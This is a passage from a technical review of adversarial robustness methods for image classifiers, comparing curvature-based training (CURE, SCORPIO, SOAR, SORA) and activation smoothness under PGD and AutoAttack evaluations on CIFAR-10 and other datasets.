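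Another entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score but a lower rank. It adds an operation to the same network after training and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. A version of Auto-PGD that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation during backpropagation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. The apparent gain was therefore due to gradient masking, which a first-order attack was enough to reveal.

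*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the network first in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) reported that the 98 networks in this category of RobustBench all date from 2018 to 2024. The leaderboard could therefore be missing a better recent result.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to match human accuracy, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards. Human accuracy on AutoAttack's examples is only about 90%. In a small study, they found that about a tenth of the perturbed images no longer fit their original labels, so some of the remaining errors are not really failures of the network.

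## Using curvature in training without a second-order attack

Adversarial training flattens the loss surface around each image. Some training methods try to produce the same flatness with less computation by penalising curvature, and others use curvature only to decide how large a training perturbation should be.

### CURE: a penalty on curvature along one direction

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* measures the flattening on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Fine-tuning the network on DeepFool examples for 20 epochs sharply reduced the eigenvalues of its input Hessian, and simple attacks then worked almost as well as complex ones. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%.

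The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature also rose from 0.43 to 0.90, equivalent to the angle falling from about 65° to 26°. Adversarial training therefore leaves less room for a second-order attack to improve on the gradient direction.

To test whether flatness causes robustness or merely accompanies it, the paper introduces a penalty called curvature regularisation (CURE). The sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$ equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random normal vectors $z$, but estimating this average takes many gradients. CURE uses a single direction that tends to have high curvature, $z = \mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2$, and a finite difference:

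$$R_{\mathrm{CURE}} = \big\|\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Training minimises $L(x) + \gamma R_{\mathrm{CURE}}$. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same between the two points, so it allows a steep slope as long as the slope is constant.

The paper sets $h$ to 1.5 and gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, $hz$ would change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by 6.9/255, close to the usual budget. The scale from 0 to 1 better fits the paper's aim of measuring curvature over a larger distance instead of at a single point.

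CURE's curvature penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong PGD attack takes about ten, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning were enough. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, CURE reached 36.3% accuracy on a ResNet-18 and 41.4% on a Wide ResNet, compared with 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively, for adversarial training. On the Wide ResNet, increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered CURE's accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. The paper predates AutoAttack and does not include a comparable test.

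Other researchers have had less success with CURE. Ma, Faghri and colleagues could not reproduce its results with either the published code or their own. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a CURE network with almost the same clean accuracy as the original ResNet-18, but its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 23.0%. Their undefended network scored 0.2%, so penalising curvature seems to help, but probably by less than the original figures suggest.

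### SCORPIO: the worst case of the quadratic model

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, proposed a penalty called SCORPIO, which uses the perturbation $v_Q$ that maximises the quadratic model within the budget. It penalises the rise in the true loss there:

$$R_{\mathrm{SCORPIO}} = L(x+v_Q) - L(x), \qquad v_Q = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(g^\top v + \tfrac12 v^\top Hv\big).$$

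They approximate $v_Q$ with the Frank-Wolfe method. Each iteration finds the point $s$ within the budget that lies furthest in the direction $g + Hv$, then moves $v$ part of the way towards it:

$$v \leftarrow (1-\gamma_k)\,v + \gamma_k\,s, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $s = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g+Hv)$. Every iterate stays within the budget, so the method needs no projection, and its step size needs no tuning. With a finite difference for $Hv$, $N$ iterations take $N+1$ forward and backward passes, so the main version, which uses three iterations, takes four.

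However, the finite difference almost removes the quadratic model from the method. Substituting it into the direction gives

$$g + Hv \approx \Big(1-\frac1h\Big)g + \frac1h\,\nabla L(x+hv).$$

At $h = 1$, this is exactly $\nabla L(x+v)$, the gradient that PGD would compute at the perturbed image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tuned $h$ and chose 1.05 for the main $\ell_\infty$ network, which gives the ordinary gradient near $x+v$ a weight of 95%.

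They also gave the penalty a weight of 1.05. Adding it to the ordinary loss gives $1.05\,L(x+v_Q) - 0.05\,L(x)$, which is almost the loss used in adversarial training. So in practice SCORPIO is very close to adversarial training with a three-step first-order attack.

This would explain why it performs so much more like adversarial training than like CURE. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with a budget of 8/255, where the margin attack lowers the correct class's lead over its strongest rival:

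| Training | No attack | Ten-step PGD on the loss | Ten-step PGD on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 82.5% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CURE | 81.1% | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| SCORPIO, three iterations | 82.7% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Ten-step PGD training | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.9% |

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts did not report AutoAttack results, but they compared PGD with SimBA, an attack that uses only the network's confidences. SimBA found a stronger perturbation than PGD for 12 of 1,000 images on the SCORPIO network and 29 on the PGD-trained network, so neither network shows strong signs of gradient masking.

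In one $\ell_2$ comparison with a budget of 0.5, training with a one-iteration version of SCORPIO gave 65.97% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 62.81% for training with three-step PGD. The difference may come from step length, because the first Frank-Wolfe step always goes to the edge of the budget. Rice and colleagues also found that single-step training came close to ten-step training at a similar $\ell_2$ budget.

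### SOAR: a bound on the quadratic model

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, penalise an estimated upper bound on the quadratic model, so they don't need to find its maximum. They combine the gradient and the Hessian in one matrix and add a 1 to the end of the perturbation:

$$\bar H = \begin{pmatrix} H & g \\ g^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar\delta = \begin{pmatrix}\delta \\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac12\bar\delta^\top\bar H\bar\delta - \tfrac12 .$$

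An $\ell_\infty$ box of half-width $\epsilon$ fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The squared length of $\bar\delta$ is therefore at most $d\epsilon^2+1$, and $\bar\delta^\top\bar H\bar\delta$ is at most this number times the largest singular value of $\bar H$. That singular value is no larger than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Ma and colleagues estimate this norm with one random normal vector $z$, which gives the penalty

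$$R_{\mathrm{SOAR}} = \frac{d\epsilon^2+1}{2}\,\|\bar H z\|_2 .$$

The last step contains a small error. The Frobenius norm is the root mean square of $\|\bar Hz\|_2$, which is at least as large as the mean. For a rank-one matrix the mean is 20% smaller, so the upper bound can fall below the true maximum. More often the bound is probably too loose, because the ball includes many perturbations outside the box. At the end of training, an $\ell_2$ attack in the ball raised the loss to 20.15, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack in the box raised it to 7.0.

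A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming robust. In logistic regression with weights $w$ and confidence $s$ in the correct class, the worst-case increase in the quadratic model of the loss has one term proportional to $(1-s)\|w\|_2$ and another proportional to $s(1-s)\|w\|_2^2$. Both terms vanish as $s$ approaches 1, so the network can lower the penalty by becoming extremely confident instead of keeping its weights small.

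This happened when Ma and colleagues computed the penalty at the original images. The network's average confidence in its top prediction reached 99.99%, and it appeared to have 89.24% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced its accuracy to 2.86%.

To prevent this, SOAR computes both the loss and the penalty at an image already perturbed by one PGD step with half the budget, so it still trains on simple adversarial examples. Although it takes only three forward and four backward passes, an epoch on a Wide ResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for ten-step PGD training.

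The results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 depend heavily on the attack. The first-order penalty in the table is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, the largest rise that a linear model allows. The last three columns show attacks from AutoAttack:

| Training of a ResNet-10 | No attack | 20-step PGD | Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% | 39.68% | 47.84% |
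| TRADES | 75.61% | 45.38% | 40.27% | 40.64% | 46.16% |
| First-order penalty | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% | 27.92% | 35.92% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% | 20.22% | 35.94% |

SOAR has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under the logit-ratio attack. Adding curvature to the first-order penalty raised accuracy by 24 points under PGD and lowered it by 9 points under the logit-ratio attack. Running PGD longer on the same loss doesn't reveal this weakness, since accuracy was still 54.69% after 1,000 steps. The drop between attacks was even larger under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74, where accuracy fell from 51.37% with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss to 0.97% with the logit ratio.

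Ma and colleagues suggest three explanations: overfitting to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, some gradient masking, and a quadratic approximation that is too inaccurate at larger budgets. Their measurements suggest masking. The final SOAR network had an average top confidence of 97.71%, compared with 70.33% for the PGD-trained one, and high confidence shrinks the cross-entropy gradient but doesn't affect the logit ratio. The Square Attack also beat PGD by 20 points without using gradients. Ma and colleagues reply that masking alone would have left 0% accuracy. This is a fair point about the $\ell_\infty$ results, but the remaining robustness is less than a first-order penalty provides.

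Qian and colleagues report 19.66% accuracy for SOAR under the full AutoAttack. This can't come from the same runs as the 18.25% under a single AutoAttack attack, because a network can't be more accurate against the whole ensemble than against one attack in it. Yet their clean and PGD accuracies for SOAR, 87.95% and 56.06%, exactly match the averages Ma and colleagues report for three networks.

Other rows match too. The PGD-trained "ResNet18" in the SOAE comparison has the same 80.64% clean accuracy and 42.86% accuracy under PGD as the ResNet-10 above, and the TRADES network has the same 45.38% under PGD. Qian and colleagues probably reused these figures. If so, the baselines came from a smaller network, which Ma and colleagues had trained without batch normalisation because SOAR did not work with it. That could explain much of SOAE training's apparent advantage on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18.

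### Catastrophic overfitting

The main risk of training with a single FGSM step per image is catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses, often within a single epoch, while clean accuracy stays high and accuracy under FGSM can rise above clean accuracy.

A one-dimensional example shows how a curved loss surface can cause this. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ along the FGSM direction changes the loss by $at - \tfrac12ct^2$. If $c = 2a/\epsilon$, the loss after the full step equals the loss at the original image, so FGSM training detects no problem. Halfway along, the loss is higher by $a\epsilon/4$, and PGD can find that point. Training with a fixed step length therefore encourages this kind of curvature.

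Teymourian and colleagues call this problem epsilon overfitting. They tracked it during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 by measuring the cosine between the gradients before and after each training perturbation. For a small step $\alpha v$,

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$. The cosine therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient. It began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

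Adding a nominal second-order term doesn't necessarily make training less like FGSM. Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, trained on perturbations from the quadratic model, but replaced $H$ with the single-score Gauss-Newton matrix $gg^\top$. Each step then follows

$$\mathrm{sign}(g + gg^\top\delta) = \mathrm{sign}\big((1+g^\top\delta)\,g\big),$$

which is just $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ unless $g^\top\delta$ is below −1. Ten steps of 1/255 from a random start therefore amount to one FGSM step of 10/255, clipped to the budget.

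On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this cut training time by 30% and gave 41.39% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.10% for ordinary PGD training. The saving comes from computing the attack's gradient once instead of ten times, and the curvature term contributes almost nothing. Gong tested robustness only with PGD.

### SORA: curvature as a guide to step length

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose against catastrophic overfitting, keeps the FGSM direction and uses curvature to choose the step length. Let $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$. Since $g^\top p = \|g\|_1$, the quadratic model along this direction is

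$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^\top Hp .$$

If $p^\top Hp$ is negative, the model peaks at

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{\|g\|_1}{p^\top Hp}.$$

Finding $p^\top Hp$ would normally take an extra gradient, but adversarial training already backpropagates through the network at the perturbed image to update the weights. Continuing that pass to the pixels gives the gradient there, $g' \approx g + \alpha Hp$. Multiplying by $p^\top$ and rearranging gives $p^\top Hp \approx (p^\top g' - \|g\|_1)/\alpha$, and therefore

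$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

The fraction in the denominator is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If the slope halves over a step, the peak is two step lengths from the start. If the fraction is 1 or more, the loss does not curve downward along $p$, so the model has no peak and SORA uses the maximum step.

In practice SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant $\alpha_0 = 0.02$ and caps the result at $2\epsilon$. This makes the rule more stable, but $\alpha^*$ is no longer the exact peak, even on a quadratic loss. With a budget of 8/255, SORA shortens the step only when the slope at the end is below about 68% of the slope at the start. If the slope falls to zero, the step is 5.1/255.

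SORA also applies the result to the next batch instead of the current one, using a moving average of the slope ratio. It therefore adapts to the network's typical loss surface rather than to each image. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights change little between batches and that catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once.

Each training image gets a random start within the budget, and each pixel value then moves by a random distance between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The printed algorithm clips the result to the valid pixel range but not to the budget, so a value can change by up to $3\epsilon$.

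Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other single-step methods on ImageNet-100 and PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the FGSM step, and AAER penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than that of the original image. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
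|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54%, 0.42% | 15.98%, 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86%, 1.90% | 49.38%, 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43%, 1.89% | 48.26%, 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88%, 35.54% | 57.26%, 18.56% |

SORA's gain is very large on PathMNIST, but on ImageNet-100 its robust accuracy was only 1.4 points above AAER's. Each method kept one configuration across all datasets, so part of the PathMNIST gap reflects how well those settings transfer to a new dataset. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competitors, but found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or ones that substantially reduced performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

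An ablation on PathMNIST tested which parts of SORA matter, using ten-step PGD:

| Version | No attack | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random step lengths per pixel | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With a clamped step size | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the step-size formula | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

Removing the formula caused a 28-point drop, which is good evidence that curvature information helps on this dataset. The random step lengths made almost no difference to robustness here, although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise the value of varied perturbations.

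On CIFAR-10, after a few early batches, SORA used the maximum step for nearly all of training. The loss was close enough to linear that the curvature estimate rarely changed the attack, so second-order information contributed little to SORA's results on that dataset. But on PathMNIST, SORA kept adjusting the step.

### Curvature in the activation function

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, changed the activation function instead of the training loss or the attack. They tested three families of smooth functions, including

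$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

which are adjustable versions of softplus and Swish. A larger $\alpha$ makes the bend at zero sharper and brings the function closer to ReLU. The largest second derivative is $\alpha/4$ for the first function and $\alpha/2$ for the second.

They trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. When they plotted accuracy against the largest second derivative, the curves for the three families nearly overlapped below 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a Wide ResNet, for CIFAR-100 and for two other adversarial training methods. The adjustable Swish reached 54.79% with a largest second derivative of 7, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU, another smooth activation function.

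Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the same peak across so many settings is more convincing than any single result. But the largest second derivative does not fully explain robust accuracy. Among the standard smooth functions they tested, ELU had the highest value, 1.0, and the lowest robust accuracy, 43.11%.

The range from 4 to 10 also depends on the scale of the network's weights. All three families satisfy $\sigma_\alpha(x) = \sigma_1(\alpha x)/\alpha$, so multiplying the weights into a unit by a constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant has the same effect as changing $\alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$ must therefore act largely through training, for example through the initial weights and weight decay, rather than by limiting which functions the network can represent.

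Yu and colleagues explain the peak with the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, whose diagonal entries were smallest in the same range for networks trained without adversarial examples. A flatter loss with respect to the weights may help a network generalise, but CURE and SOAR aim for flatness with respect to the pixels. The adjustable functions give the logits curvature with respect to the input, yet with a largest second derivative of 7 they produced more robust networks than ReLU did. Smoothness alone was not enough, since ordinary Swish reached only 48.08%.
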